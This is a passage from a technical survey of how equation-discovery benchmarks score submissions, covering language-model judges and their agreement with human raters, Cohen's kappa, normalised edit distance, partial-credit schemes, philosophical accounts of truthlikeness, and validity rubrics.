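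A benchmark can restore a fixed boundary by limiting which inputs an agent can query. SciLaws-Parallel moves any input outside the permitted range to the nearest boundary and tells the agent. Huang and colleagues score only the structure of the submission in this setting, although they could test submissions beyond the boundary, where no agent has data.

Noise can hide a small term anywhere in the range, so an agent may be unable to identify a law even when it can choose its inputs. In SciLaws-Parallel, the noise is up to about a third as large as the variation in the hidden law's output. The smallest query budget allows 100 distinct inputs with three measurements each. Averaging all 300 measurements reduces the noise to about 2% of that variation, so an agent could easily miss an added term that contributes only 1%. The structural score would still count the term as missing.

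## Equivalence judged by a language model

LLM-SRBench, NewtonBench and SciLaws-Parallel all score structure with a model judge, a language model that compares the submission with the hidden law and decides whether, or how closely, they match. The judge can read almost any notation, but it can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

### Why benchmarks turned to judges

Algebra software such as SymPy compares formulas, but many systems submit programs. On LLM-SRBench, LaSR returns an expression, LLM-SR returns a Python function, and SGA returns a class for the machine-learning library PyTorch. Each format needs its own translator before SymPy can compare the answer with the hidden law. In NewtonBench, one correct answer to a refraction problem stores an intermediate value, takes its arccosine and converts the result to degrees. A translator would have to substitute the stored value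 and recognise the conversion function.

Shojaee and colleagues chose GPT-4o as a judge because measures such as the recovery rate often fail to detect that two expressions written in different forms are equivalent. Zheng and colleagues also describe rule-based checks as brittle for complicated expressions.

### What the judge reads and answers

Before GPT-4o judges a submission in LLM-SRBench, a program masks the constants and removes the comments, since a comment could mislead the judge, for example by calling the formula correct. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o then decides whether any parameter values would make the submission equivalent to the hidden law. It writes out its reasoning before it answers yes or no. This order matters because a language model writes one word after another, so its reasoning can only affect a verdict that comes later.

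Taken literally, this question is the one-way test, so superfluous terms don't count against a submission, and D also passes if the placeholders cover exponents. GPT-4o and the people who check its verdicts may not always interpret the question this way, so some of their disagreements could come from different interpretations of the question rather than from the algebra.

*SURFACEBENCH* prints one of GPT-4o's verdicts, on a submission for the law √(q/(E·ε))/(2√π), which gives the distance from an electric charge q at which its field has strength E. GPT-4o accepts the submission on the grounds that it matches the law if its first two parameters multiply to 1 and its third equals 1. This kind of reasoning is useful because a program can test it by substituting the proposed values.

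NewtonBench leaves the submission's constants visible and explains in a longer prompt how to treat them. The prompt tells the judge to allow for renamed variables and rearranged terms. It also suggests first putting both equations into the same form, for instance by rewriting ln(x²) as 2·ln(x). This rewrite is valid only for positive x, which suits NewtonBench's physical quantities. Seven worked examples follow, in which five submissions are accepted and two are rejected.

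*LLM-ACES* (2026), which presents a method for discovering the equations of systems that change over time, uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge and gives it a fixed procedure. The judge receives both equations, with their fitted constants, and the range of each variable. It expands products, collects like terms and applies identities only where they hold within those ranges. It then replaces the coefficients with a generic constant but keeps the exponents. The equations match if their terms correspond one to one and their exponents agree to within 0.005.

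Under these rules, submission A would pass and B, C and D would fail. The rules would also accept an exponent of 2.72 in place of e, which is too lenient for noise-free data. The procedure specifies several things that LLM-SRBench's prompt does not, including whether exponents are free and whether extra terms count as errors.

### How often judges agree with people

LLM-SRBench reports that GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators on 123 of 130 randomly sampled problems (94.6%), which two of its authors had assessed independently. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 97%. The paper does not say how many of the seven disagreements were false acceptances.

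Zheng and colleagues tested four language models as judges on 120 human-labeled pairs of equations. Nemotron-nano-8b, the smallest, agreed with the labels on 83.3% of pairs, and GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.8%. GPT-4.1 and Nemotron-ultra-253b both reached 98.3%, disagreeing with the labels on two pairs each.

GPT-4.1's agreement rose with the number of worked examples, from 93.3% of pairs with none to 95.8% with one, 96.7% with three and 98.3% with all seven, so its errors fell from eight to two. The paper does not mention a separate set of pairs for developing the prompt. If the researchers chose the examples after seeing errors on these 120 pairs, its agreement on new pairs would probably be below 98.3%.

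One of GPT-4.1's two errors was the disputed acceptance of a base-10 logarithm. The other was a false rejection for the same hidden law, ln(N0^1.5)·exp(−λ + √t). The submission was

exp(ln(1.5·ln N0) − λ + √t).

Since exp(ln a + b) equals a·exp(b), the submission simplifies to 1.5·ln(N0)·exp(−λ + √t). This is the hidden law, because ln(N0^1.5) equals 1.5·ln(N0). The two expressions agree whenever N0 is greater than 1. GPT-4.1 missed the cancellation, which algebra software does routinely once N0 is declared positive.

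GPT-4.1 did recognise three other correct answers in unusual forms, including one that replaced a square root with a fourth root of squared quantities. All three pairs were equivalent, so they tested only for false rejections. The benchmark's scores come from a different judge, Nemotron-ultra-253b, which Zheng and colleagues chose because it performed well and is openly available. It made as many errors as GPT-4.1, but possibly on different pairs.

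Xia and colleagues ask GPT-OSS-120B for ten verdicts on each submission. They accept the verdict if all ten agree and otherwise have a person decide. In a preliminary study of 121 cases, unanimous verdicts matched human ones 98.3% of the time. The judge in *LLM-ACES* agreed with a manual review on 98.4% of comparisons.

SciLaws-Bench has the most careful validation of the group. Its judge for structure, GPT-5.4-mini, chooses one of five scores from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. Huang and colleagues selected 135 submissions, 15 from each of nine models, with a spread of scores from the judge. Five experts rated every submission without seeing the judge's score or the model's name. The researchers compared the judge with the experts' majority vote, or with their median if there was no majority. They did the same for a second judge, which checks whether formulas meet scientific requirements.

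| Study | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | GPT-4o | 130 problems | 94.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nemotron-ultra-253b | 120 pairs | 98.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, ten verdicts | 121 cases | 98.3% when unanimous |
| Huang and colleagues, structure | GPT-5.4-mini with code | 135 submissions | 66.7% exact, 98.5% within one level |
| Huang and colleagues, validity | GPT-5.4-mini with code | 892 checks on 135 submissions | 92% |

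These percentages cannot be used to rank the judges, because the samples differ in difficulty and a five-level score is harder to match exactly than a yes-or-no answer.

### Kappa and rare correct answers

A judge's raw agreement with people can be high just because most submissions are wrong. If seven of 130 submissions are correct, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people on the other 123, or 94.6%, which is the same rate as GPT-4o's.

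Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are three hypothetical sets of verdicts on 130 submissions, each with seven disagreements:

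| Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 66 | 94.6% | 50% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 11 | 94.6% | 85% | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 0 |

The LLM-SRBench validation could resemble any of these, because the paper reports neither kappa nor the number of correct answers in the sample. The second and third are closer to the benchmark's typical results, since the best method solved less than a third of the transformed problems.

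For SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues report a kappa between the judge and the expert majority of 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure. Between pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 for validity and from 0.74 to 0.90 for structure. The judge therefore agreed with the majority about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though its kappa for validity was at the bottom of their range.

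The figure for structure, 0.84, is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With five levels and quadratic weights, a one-level disagreement counts one sixteenth as much as a four-level one. The judge's score differed from the experts' by one level on 43 of the 135 submissions and by more than one level on two. This is acceptable for an average score, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the one-level difference between 0.75 and 1 decides whether a submission counts as a full recovery of the law, so the weighted kappa is little evidence of how reliably the judge identifies full recoveries.

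False acceptances inflate low scores proportionally more than high ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5.4% of submissions and all its errors are false acceptances. A true symbolic accuracy of 5% would then be measured as 10.4%, and more than half of the accepted submissions would be wrong. A true accuracy of 30% would be measured as 35.4%, a much smaller relative error. If all the errors were false rejections, 30% would be measured as 24.6%.

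Such low scores are common. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) adds a diagnostic step to existing search methods and tests it on the synthetic LLM-SRBench problems, using the same ten-verdict procedure as Xia and colleagues. With the language model Qwen3.5-27B, LLM-SR's symbolic accuracy rose from 3.88% to 5.68%, or from 15 to 22 correct answers in 387 runs. A judge that accepted 1.7% of wrong answers would add about six false successes to either total. The same judge scored both versions, so its errors may partly cancel, but a gain of seven is too small to trust without checking the accepted equations. A person could check all 37 in an afternoon, which would remove the false acceptances but would not find correct answers that the judge had rejected.

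A sample like the one for SciLaws-Bench also lets researchers correct the recovery rate statistically. Suppose a judge gives 20% of all submissions a score of 1 and 30% a score of 0.75. If experts find full recovery in 80% of the first group, 10% of the second and none of the rest, the corrected recovery rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%, or 19%.

### Do the test pairs include near misses?

An agreement rate applies only to pairs like those in the sample. The original LLM-SRBench experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and a random sample of these models' answers probably contains many formulas that look nothing like the law and are easy to reject. A stronger system is more likely to get most terms right and one wrong, or to submit an exponent of 1.52 instead of 1.5. A judge's rate of false acceptances could therefore rise as systems improve, even if the judge stays the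 same.

NewtonBench's validation raises a similar doubt. Both of GPT-4.1's errors involved the same decay law, which is not among the 108 altered laws listed in the paper, so at least some of the test pairs came from outside the final benchmark. The repeated error also suggests that mistakes cluster around certain kinds of formula. If they do, they would not average out over repeated runs.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026) has a much larger test, but of a far easier task, recognising that two integers are equal rather than checking an identity between two formulas. It compares GPT-5's verdicts with those of fixed rules on 70,431 answers to exam questions whose correct answer is an integer. The two agreed 99.31% of the time. Of the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 accepted the answer in 351 and rejected it in 132. This suggests a tendency to accept, although some disagreements may have arisen because the rules extracted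 the wrong number from an answer. The paper itself concludes that GPT-5 has no systematic tendency either way.

NewtonBench's own laws could supply a harder test. Each of its 36 sequences, including the original law, contains six pairs of similar but different formulas, for a total of 216 pairs. A judge should reject nearly all of them, except the few where the rule on constants leaves the answer open. A judge that rejected 216 clear cases without error would have a false acceptance rate below about 1.4% on such pairs, with 95% confidence. Algebraic rewrites of each law would test for false rejections. None of these pairs would need human labels, because how each pair was made determines the right answer.

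### When papers use different judges

Later papers often report symbolic accuracy on LLM-SRBench problems, but not all use the same judge. Wang and colleagues keep GPT-4o and cite the original agreement rate of 94.6%, although that figure comes from other methods' submissions. Xia and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B with human tie-breaking. Saveliev and colleagues use GPT-5, with an extra line in the prompt because judges had been altering the constants in the true equation.

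A change to the judge may improve it, but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. On NewtonBench's test pairs, GPT-4.1's agreement with people differed by five percentage points when only the number of worked examples changed. That difference is larger than the symbolic accuracy of some methods on LLM-SRBench.

A paper that introduces a new judge should therefore use it to score the old methods' submissions as well. This requires researchers to publish the submitted equations along with the scores. A judge with openly available weights also helps, because nobody can withdraw it or change it without notice.

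### Favouring a judge's own model family

Many judges score models from their own family. GPT-4o judged GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on LLM-SRBench. Xia and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and also test it. In SciLaws-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini judges 14 models, including itself and five other GPT models.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) studies how to choose among a model's answers to maths and science problems, and it has each model judge its own answers. The paper lists this self-judging as a limitation and rescores the same answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its comparisons.

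The main danger in an equivalence test is probably that the judge makes the same mistakes as the system it is judging. A model that confuses two functions when writing a formula may confuse them again when judging one, and a related model may do the same. Hiding the submitting system's name from the judge does not prevent this.

The SciLaws-Bench results show no obvious favouritism by the judge, GPT-5.4-mini. It gave its own submissions an average structure score of 42.6%, the second lowest of the 14 models, and gave GPT-6 the highest, 72.5%. A small bias is still possible, and it could change the order of close results such as Claude Opus 5.5's 58.7% and GPT-5.5's 58.3%. Comparing the judge's scores with the experts' separately for GPT models and other models would test for bias directly. Huang and colleagues report agreement only for all models together, and with 15 submissions per model,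 they could detect only a large bias.

NewtonBench avoids most of this problem, since none of the 11 models it tests is a Nemotron model.

### Combining judges with other checks

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) runs a SymPy check on answers to research-level mathematics problems. Three language models from different companies then vote on the answers that SymPy rejects. This saves work, and the judges can accept correct answers that SymPy rejected because of their unusual form. But they never see the answers that SymPy accepts, so their votes can raise a score but not lower it. The judges also see in their prompt that the automated checker marked the answer as incorrect, which may influence them.

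*CircuitSense* (2025), a benchmark on electronic circuits, checks symbolic equations without a language model as judge. It subtracts one formula from the other in SymPy and, if the algebra is too hard, compares them at 100 random complex frequencies. This works well for circuits because many of their equations are ratios of polynomials, which can be tested reliably at random points.

When a law has free constants, a scorer has to refit them before comparing values. A judge can help by proposing the constants, as GPT-4o did in the *SURFACEBENCH* example. A program can then substitute them and compare the two formulas at random points. If the judge accepts C for the altered gravity law, this comparison will reveal the mistake. If the judge rejects a submission, the program can refit it and, if the error drops to rounding level, send it for review. Refitting tests only whether the submission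 can match the law, so formulas vague enough to match many laws still need a separate rule.

**Judges that run code.** The structure judge in SciLaws-Bench can inspect the two programs and run small tests on them. A test at a few points would have shown GPT-4.1 that the nested exponential and the decay law have the same values. Huang and colleagues tell the judge to accept a change of logarithm base if the coefficients change to match, and to penalise missing terms even when the predictions are close. Without the second instruction, a judge that relies on a few numerical tests could accept a good approximation.

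Zheng and colleagues suggest repeating verdicts to reduce errors. Taking the majority works when the errors are random. If three judges each accept a wrong answer 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority accepts it only 0.7% of the time. But hard pairs tend to mislead several judges at once, and one judge asked ten times may repeat the same mistake. If a judge gets a certain pair wrong 99% of the time, all ten of its verdicts will be wrong about 90% of the time, and a person who reviews only split votes will not see those cases.

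It is probably most reliable to try algebra first, then a numerical test with refitted constants, and to use a language model judge only for the cases that remain. People can then settle the cases where the methods disagree and check a random sample of those where they agree, because errors the methods share would otherwise go unnoticed.

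## Partial credit for incomplete and approximate laws

A pass/fail rule gives zero both to an equation with one wrong exponent and to one that is wrong throughout, so several benchmarks award partial credit. A submission can be partly right in two ways, but most of these scores measure only one.

An **incomplete** law has only some of the right parts. For example, the formula c·m1·m2, where c is a fitted constant, depends on the masses in the same way as the altered gravity law but leaves out the distance.

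An **approximate** law has the wrong form but predicts well under some conditions. Newton's theory of gravity is the standard example. It describes a force between masses, while Einstein's general relativity describes a curvature of space and time, so their equations have few terms in common. Yet the best-known error in Newton's planetary predictions, for the orbit of Mercury, is only 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century.

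Some laws are both incomplete and approximate. In Newtonian physics, an observer moving at speed v assigns the position x − v·t to an event at position x and time t. Einstein's version, the Lorentz transformation, divides x − v·t by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Newtonian formula is incomplete because it lacks the square root, but it is accurate to within 1% up to about 14% of the speed of light. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) warn in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* that data from a narrow range cannot distinguish the two. If a system's data cover only low speeds, x − v·t is a sensible answer, although it lacks more than half of the true formula.

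### Edit distance

Matsubara and colleagues proposed a score for near misses as part of SRSD, their revision of the Feynman problems with realistic input ranges. It counts the changes needed to turn the submission's expression tree into the hidden law's. Each change inserts, deletes or renames one node, and the edit distance d is the smallest number of changes that works. The normalised edit distance is

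NED = min(1, d / number of nodes in the hidden law's tree)

A score of 0 means the trees match, and 1 is the worst score. For example, c·m1·m2 needs four insertions to become the altered gravity law: the division, the power, r and the exponent. The law has nine nodes, so the NED is 4/9, or 0.44.

Before comparing the trees, a program simplifies both formulas with SymPy, merges known constants into single numbers and replaces those numbers with a common symbol. The formula 4πμB/h becomes C·X1·X2. Matsubara and colleagues ignore the values of coefficients because they want to measure similarity of form. If the program also replaces exponents, A, B and D all have a distance of zero, and the textbook law gets a perfect score. If it keeps the values of exponents, B and D each have an NED of 1/9, or 0.11.

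C does much worse. Its tree has 17 nodes, so turning it into the nine-node law takes eight deletions and at least one other change, which gives it an NED of 1. A submission that always returns the same force needs only eight insertions and gets 0.89. NED therefore ranks a formula that ignores all three variables above C, which is accurate to within 5%.

The Lorentz transformation shows the same problem. Its expression tree has 14 nodes, and x − v·t lacks nine of them, so its NED is 0.64. The full formula with a plus sign in the square root, √(1 + v²/c²), differs by only one node, so its NED is 0.07. Yet its errors are larger than those of x − v·t at every speed, because dividing by the correct square root increases the result, while dividing by the altered one decreases it. Edit distance measures how incomplete a law is, but not how well it approximates the truth.

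### What edit distance adds to a benchmark

The main benefit of partial credit is that it can distinguish between methods that recover almost no laws. Matsubara and colleagues made a second version of every SRSD problem by adding one to three dummy variables unrelated to the output. On the hardest 50 of these problems, seven of the eight methods recovered no laws and the eighth, DSR, recovered 2%, but the methods' average NED ranged from 0.80 to 1.00.

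Edit distance also penalizes formulas that fit the data well but have the wrong form. On the problems with dummy variables, about 45% of DSR's equations with an R² above 0.999 used at least one dummy variable. A term like this barely changes R² if its contribution is small, but edit distance counts every node in it. On the easy problems without dummy variables, a neural network called E2E had an R² above 0.999 on 27% of problems, but its average NED was 1.00.

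Matsubara and colleagues also checked whether the measure agrees with human judgment. They asked 23 volunteers, who all had or were working towards a doctorate, to rate submitted equations from 1 (completely different from the true equation) to 5 (equivalent to it). The ratings had a correlation of −0.416 with NED and 0.005 with R². The negative sign is expected because a lower NED is better.

This supports edit distance less than the contrast suggests. A correlation of −0.416 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers asked the volunteers how different the equations were, which favours a measure of form over one of fit. The equations came from 24 problems, and the researchers chose each equation because it had either the best R² or the best NED. If many of them had an R² close to 1, there was little variation in R² for the ratings to follow.

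Researchers still use NED. *GESR* (2026), which presents a genetic programming method, reports an average NED of 0.602 on the hard SRSD problems, compared with 0.744 for PySR. On the easy problems, it reports 0.448 for PySR, whereas Matsubara and colleagues reported 0.269. This gap of 0.18 for the same program and benchmark is larger than many differences between methods, so an NED from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

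### SymbolicArena's combined score

*SymbolicArena* gives a submission 1 if Claude Opus 5, its model judge, rules it equivalent to the hidden law. Any other valid submission gets

score = 0.5 · (S · V · O)^(1/3)

S is one minus a normalised tree distance. V and O are F1 scores for how well the submission's variables and operators match the law's. An F1 score combines the share of the submission's items that belong in the law with the share of the law's items that the submission includes. The formula c·m1·m2 has two of the law's three variables and no wrong ones, so its V is 0.8. It has one of the law's three operators (multiplication, but not division or power), so its O is 0.5.

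The result depends on how the tree distance is normalised, which the paper does not specify. One of its examples suggests that it divides the distance by the combined number of nodes in both formulas. The hidden law was sin(x1) + sin(x2²), and PySR returned the same formula plus 0.0000000117. The judge ruled this not equivalent, and it scored 0.4886. In SymPy's form, the law has seven nodes and the submission has eight. Dividing the one change by seven, as SRSD does, would give a score of 0.475, while dividing it by the combined 15 gives exactly 0.4886.

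The table shows both versions for the gravity submissions, assuming that the scorer compares the values of exponents but not of other constants, and that the judge rejects A. The errors for D and c·m1·m2 are calculated with the most favourable constant.

| Submission | Largest error, r from 1 to 10 | Score, dividing by the law's size | Score, dividing by the combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant three times too large | 200% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
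| B: exponent 1.52 | 4.5% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| C: sum of three terms | 4.6% | 0 | 0.40 |
| D: inverse-square law | 52% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| c·m1·m2 | 94% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

B and D tie in both versions because each has one wrong node out of nine. Tree distance ignores how close two numbers are, so replacing 1.5 with 1.52 is penalized as much as replacing it with 2. PySR's formula with the tiny extra constant also scores 0.49, although its NMSE was below 10⁻¹⁴ and most scientists would call it correct.

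C's score depends almost entirely on the divisor. In the first version S is zero, and multiplying by it removes the credit for finding all the variables.

An average of this score doesn't show how many laws a method recovered. The best of the 15 methods, FePySR, averaged 48.1 out of 100. A method could get that by narrowly missing every law, or by recovering 30% of them and averaging 26 on the rest. A benchmark has to report the share of answers equivalent to the true law separately to distinguish these cases.

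### Lists of features

Hua and colleagues use two graded scores for form. For the first, GPT-4o compares the skeletons of the submission and the hidden law and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well their structures correspond. The second uses no language model. It averages six similarities, each also between 0 and 1:

- the overlap between the sets of operators, of functions such as sine, and of variables (three separate scores),
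- the ratio of the numbers of constants,
- the ratio of two complexity counts, and
- the share of characters that match, position by position, after a placeholder replaces every variable.

Two cases from the paper show how this average can mislead. In the first, the hidden skeleton was C + (C·x² + C·x)/x, and the researchers' own model submitted C·x + C. These describe the same straight lines except at x = 0, so the answer is correct. But without further simplification, the six similarities average about 0.6, because the submission lacks the division and the square, and almost none of the characters line up.

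In the second case, the law was C·x1 + C·arctan(C·x0 + C) + C. The submission C·x0 + C·x1 + C leaves out the arctangent, the law's only nonlinear part, but still scores about 0.57. A correct answer and a badly incomplete one therefore get nearly the same score.

The two graded scores also rank methods differently. PySR ranked second of 13 methods on the GPT-4o score and tenth on the six-feature score. Neither ranking is obviously right, because "structural similarity" has no agreed definition.

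Training results from the same paper show that a model's predictions can improve without its equations getting closer to the form of the true laws. Hua and colleagues first trained a model on example equations, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for both form and fit. The second stage raised the average R² from 0.62 to 0.81, but the feature score fell slightly, from 0.613 to 0.607, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.456 to 0.436.

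### Five levels of recovery

The simulator version of SciLaws-Bench hides a variant of a published formula. Huang and colleagues score each submission on five levels:

| Score | What the submission recovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing relevant, or the submission is invalid |
| 0.25 | relevant variables or trends |
| 0.5 | the published formula |
| 0.75 | the published formula and most of the added terms |
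| 1 | the full structure, with consistent signs and scales for the coefficients |

A model judge assigns the level, usually within one step of the level experts would choose. A wrong exponent counts as a structural error, just as a missing term does. Wrong coefficients can lower a score from 1 to 0.75 but no further, unless a wrong sign or order of magnitude changes the mechanism.

These levels match a scientific idea of progress more closely than a node count does. If Newton's law is the published formula and the r^1.5 law is the hidden variant, D gets 0.5 and c·m1·m2 gets 0.25. C includes all the variables and the right trend, so it would probably also get 0.25, with no extra credit for its accuracy.

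The meaning of a 0.75 score can depend on how many terms the hidden law adds. If it adds three, the system may have found two of them. If it adds only one, finding "most" of the terms is the same as finding all of them, so the score probably means that the term is right but its coefficient is wrong.

Averaging also gives each step equal weight, although finding the last missing term may be much harder than identifying the relevant variables. GPT-4o-mini averaged 33.5 out of 100 without recovering any full law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and recovered the full law on 42% of tasks.

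### Credit for a remembered formula

On this scale, a system can get 0.5 for submitting a published formula it remembers. In Huang and colleagues' recall test, all 14 models could reproduce the published formula for 11 of the 118 problems, and no model could reproduce it for 46. The researchers then compared how often the models recovered the published form (a score of at least 0.5) with how often they recovered the full law in the simulator.

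| Problems | Published form recovered | Full law recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recalled by all 14 models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Formula recalled by none | 61% | 12–13% |

The Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a substance absorbs to its concentration, is an extreme case. All 14 models recovered the published form in the simulator, which earned each of them at least half credit, but none found all of the new structure in the hidden law.

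Memory may not explain the whole gap between 92% and 61%. Formulas that every model can recall tend to be famous and short, and short formulas are easier to find from data. The memory test may also have used a different formula from the one behind the hidden law, because Huang and colleagues chose the first for its predictive accuracy and the second for having little systematic pattern in its errors. And models often reach the published form even when they cannot recall it from a short description, as the 61% shows. Running the same tasks with anonymous variables would help separate recall from inference.

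The published formula is a useful baseline because a program that submitted it every time would score 50 without learning anything from the data. Seven of the 14 models averaged less than that. They may still have learned something, since they were not told the formula, but an average of 50 is no evidence that a model found new structure. The share of submissions that score 0.75 or 1 is more informative.

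### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem, called truthlikeness or verisimilitude, since the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that truth is a coarse-grained property and that some falsehoods seem closer to it than others. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) quotes Karl Popper on why science needs such a notion. He wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

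Popper's definition compares what follows from each theory. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if:

- every true statement that follows from A also follows from B,
- every false statement that follows from B also follows from A, and
- B has at least one additional true consequence, or A has at least one additional false one.

In other words, B must gain truths without gaining falsehoods, or lose falsehoods without losing truths. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet either condition relative to another theory. The proof begins with a false consequence f, which B must have because it is false.

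1. Suppose B has a true consequence t that A lacks. Then "t and f" is false and follows from B. It does not follow from A, because t would then follow from A too. So B has gained a falsehood.
2. Suppose instead that A has a false consequence g that B lacks. The statement "f is false or g is true" is true, because f is false, and it follows from A because g does. It does not follow from B, because B implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has lost a truth.

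Either way, B breaks one of the first two conditions. In the gravity example, Popper's definition can rank the exact law above B and D but cannot rank B above D, so it is as strict as a pass/fail score.

### Miller's argument about language

Tichý and others proposed instead counting how many basic facts a theory gets right. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is for cold, rainy and windy weather, and another is for cold, dry and still weather. The first has one error and the second has three, so the first seems closer to the truth.

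Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. In his example, weather is Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities.

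| | In the usual words | In the new words |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| First forecast | cold, rainy, windy (1 mistake) | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan (3 mistakes) |
| Second forecast | cold, dry, still (3 mistakes) | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan (1 mistake) |

The forecasts have not changed, but their order has reversed.

One reply is that rain and wind are real features of the weather, while "Minnesotan" is an artificial combination. Logic alone cannot support this, because "rainy" can also be defined as either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan. The reply needs another basis, such as which properties have their own causes and effects or which ones instruments measure directly.

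Another reply is to accept that closeness is relative. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella cares about rain, so it makes sense to count mistakes about rain. On this view, a statement about closeness to the truth is incomplete until we specify which questions matter.

A third option is to score a theory only by its truth value and its logical strength, meaning how much it rules out. This avoids relying on vocabulary but fails to capture the intended difference between the two forecasts. Both are false, and each rules out all but one of the eight possible kinds of weather, so they must get the same score.

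### Rewriting an equation

Edit distance counts nodes the way Tichý's approach counts facts, so Miller's objection applies to it too. Suppose the hidden law is the formula for kinetic energy, ½·m·v², where m is mass and v is speed. One system submits ½·m·v³ and another ½·m²·v². A physicist could describe the motion just as well using mass and momentum, p = m·v. The table gives the edit distance from the hidden law in each set of variables, with exponents compared by value.

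| | In mass and speed | In mass and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden law | ½·m·v² | ½·p²/m |
| First submission | ½·m·v³ (1 change) | ½·p³/m² (3 changes) |
| Second submission | ½·m²·v² (2 changes) | ½·p² (2 changes) |

The first submission is closer in speed, and the second is closer in momentum. Momentum is an ordinary physical quantity, unlike "Minnesotan", so the first reply to Miller helps little here.

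The choice of operators also affects the score. The table treats division as an operator, but SymPy writes p²/m as p² times m^−1. With SymPy's trees, the first submission needs two changes in mass and momentum and the second needs three, so the first is closer again. SymPy's convention also shrinks the tree of the altered gravity law from nine nodes to seven, which raises the NED of a wrong exponent from 0.11 to 0.14.

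A benchmark can handle the variables by measuring distance in terms of the inputs it gives the system. This is a reasonable rule for comparing systems on one problem. But a normalized edit distance (NED) of 0.14 then depends on the notation in which the two formulas are written, and it may not mean the same thing on another problem.

Operators are harder to standardise, because simplification software does not always reduce equivalent formulas to the same form. A scorer could instead search for the smallest distance between any form of the submission and any form of the law. This fails if the distance is normalised by tree size, because adding and subtracting the same long expression in both formulas makes their trees larger without changing their meaning or the number of changes between them. The normalised distance between any two formulas can therefore be made arbitrarily small. The search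 would need a limit on tree size or a plain count of changes.

### Predictions and the choice of domain

Scores based on predictions avoid this problem. An object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 3 m/s has a momentum of 6 kg·m/s and an energy of 9 joules. The first submission predicts an energy of 27 joules whether it is written with speed or with momentum.

But the ranking now depends on which objects the scorer tests. In these units, the first submission is wrong by a factor of v and the second by a factor of m. If speeds range from 0.9 to 1.1 and masses from 1 to 10, the first is always within 10% of the truth, while the second can be ten times too large. The second submission would rank higher if the two ranges were swapped.

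The choice of test points can also make the score depend on notation again. Points spread evenly over speed are not spread evenly over momentum when the masses vary, so the average error can depend on which variable is sampled. The largest error over a fixed set of physical conditions does not depend on the choice of variables.

The choice of domain is easier to justify than the choice of notation, because a law's users know where they intend to apply it. The formula x − v·t is as good as the Lorentz transformation for engineers working with cars, but it is useless for physicists working with a particle accelerator.

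A benchmark could therefore give credit for approximation by reporting the range over which a submission stays within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, B stays accurate far beyond the range of the data and C only slightly beyond it, while D fails inside it. Reporting this range separates B from D, which have the same score in SymbolicArena, and shows how far a user can trust each formula.

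## Requiring validity, explanation or evidence besides the equation

All the measures so far score the submitted equation, by its form or by its predictions. Three benchmarks from 2026 also require something else, and each requires something different:

- **Validity:** the equation must behave as the science of its subject demands. A formula for an amount of gas, for example, must never give a negative amount.
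- **Explanation:** the system must describe in words how the law works, and the description must be right.
- **Evidence:** the system's own recorded experiments must justify what it claims.

A submission can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Submission D, the inverse-square law, is a valid law of attraction but not the hidden one. A system that measured the force at only one distance could still guess the r^1.5 law and explain it correctly.

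### Validity rubrics in SciLaws-Bench

Because the real-data part of SciLaws-Bench has no hidden law, Huang and colleagues drew up a fixed list of requirements for each problem, based on the papers behind it. Some concern behaviour, such as rising with a certain input, staying within bounds or approaching a known limit. Others concern form, such as depending on a particular variable. The validity score is

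S_V = a · M/N

where N is the number of requirements and M is the number that the submission meets. The factor a is 1 if the submission passes a separate check for gaming and 0 if it fails.

A model judge decides each item, mostly by running the submitted code. It varies one input over its observed range, holds the others at their medians and checks how the output changes. This can miss errors that appear only when two inputs are extreme at once. The judge ignores the accuracy of the coefficients because the predictive-fit score covers that.

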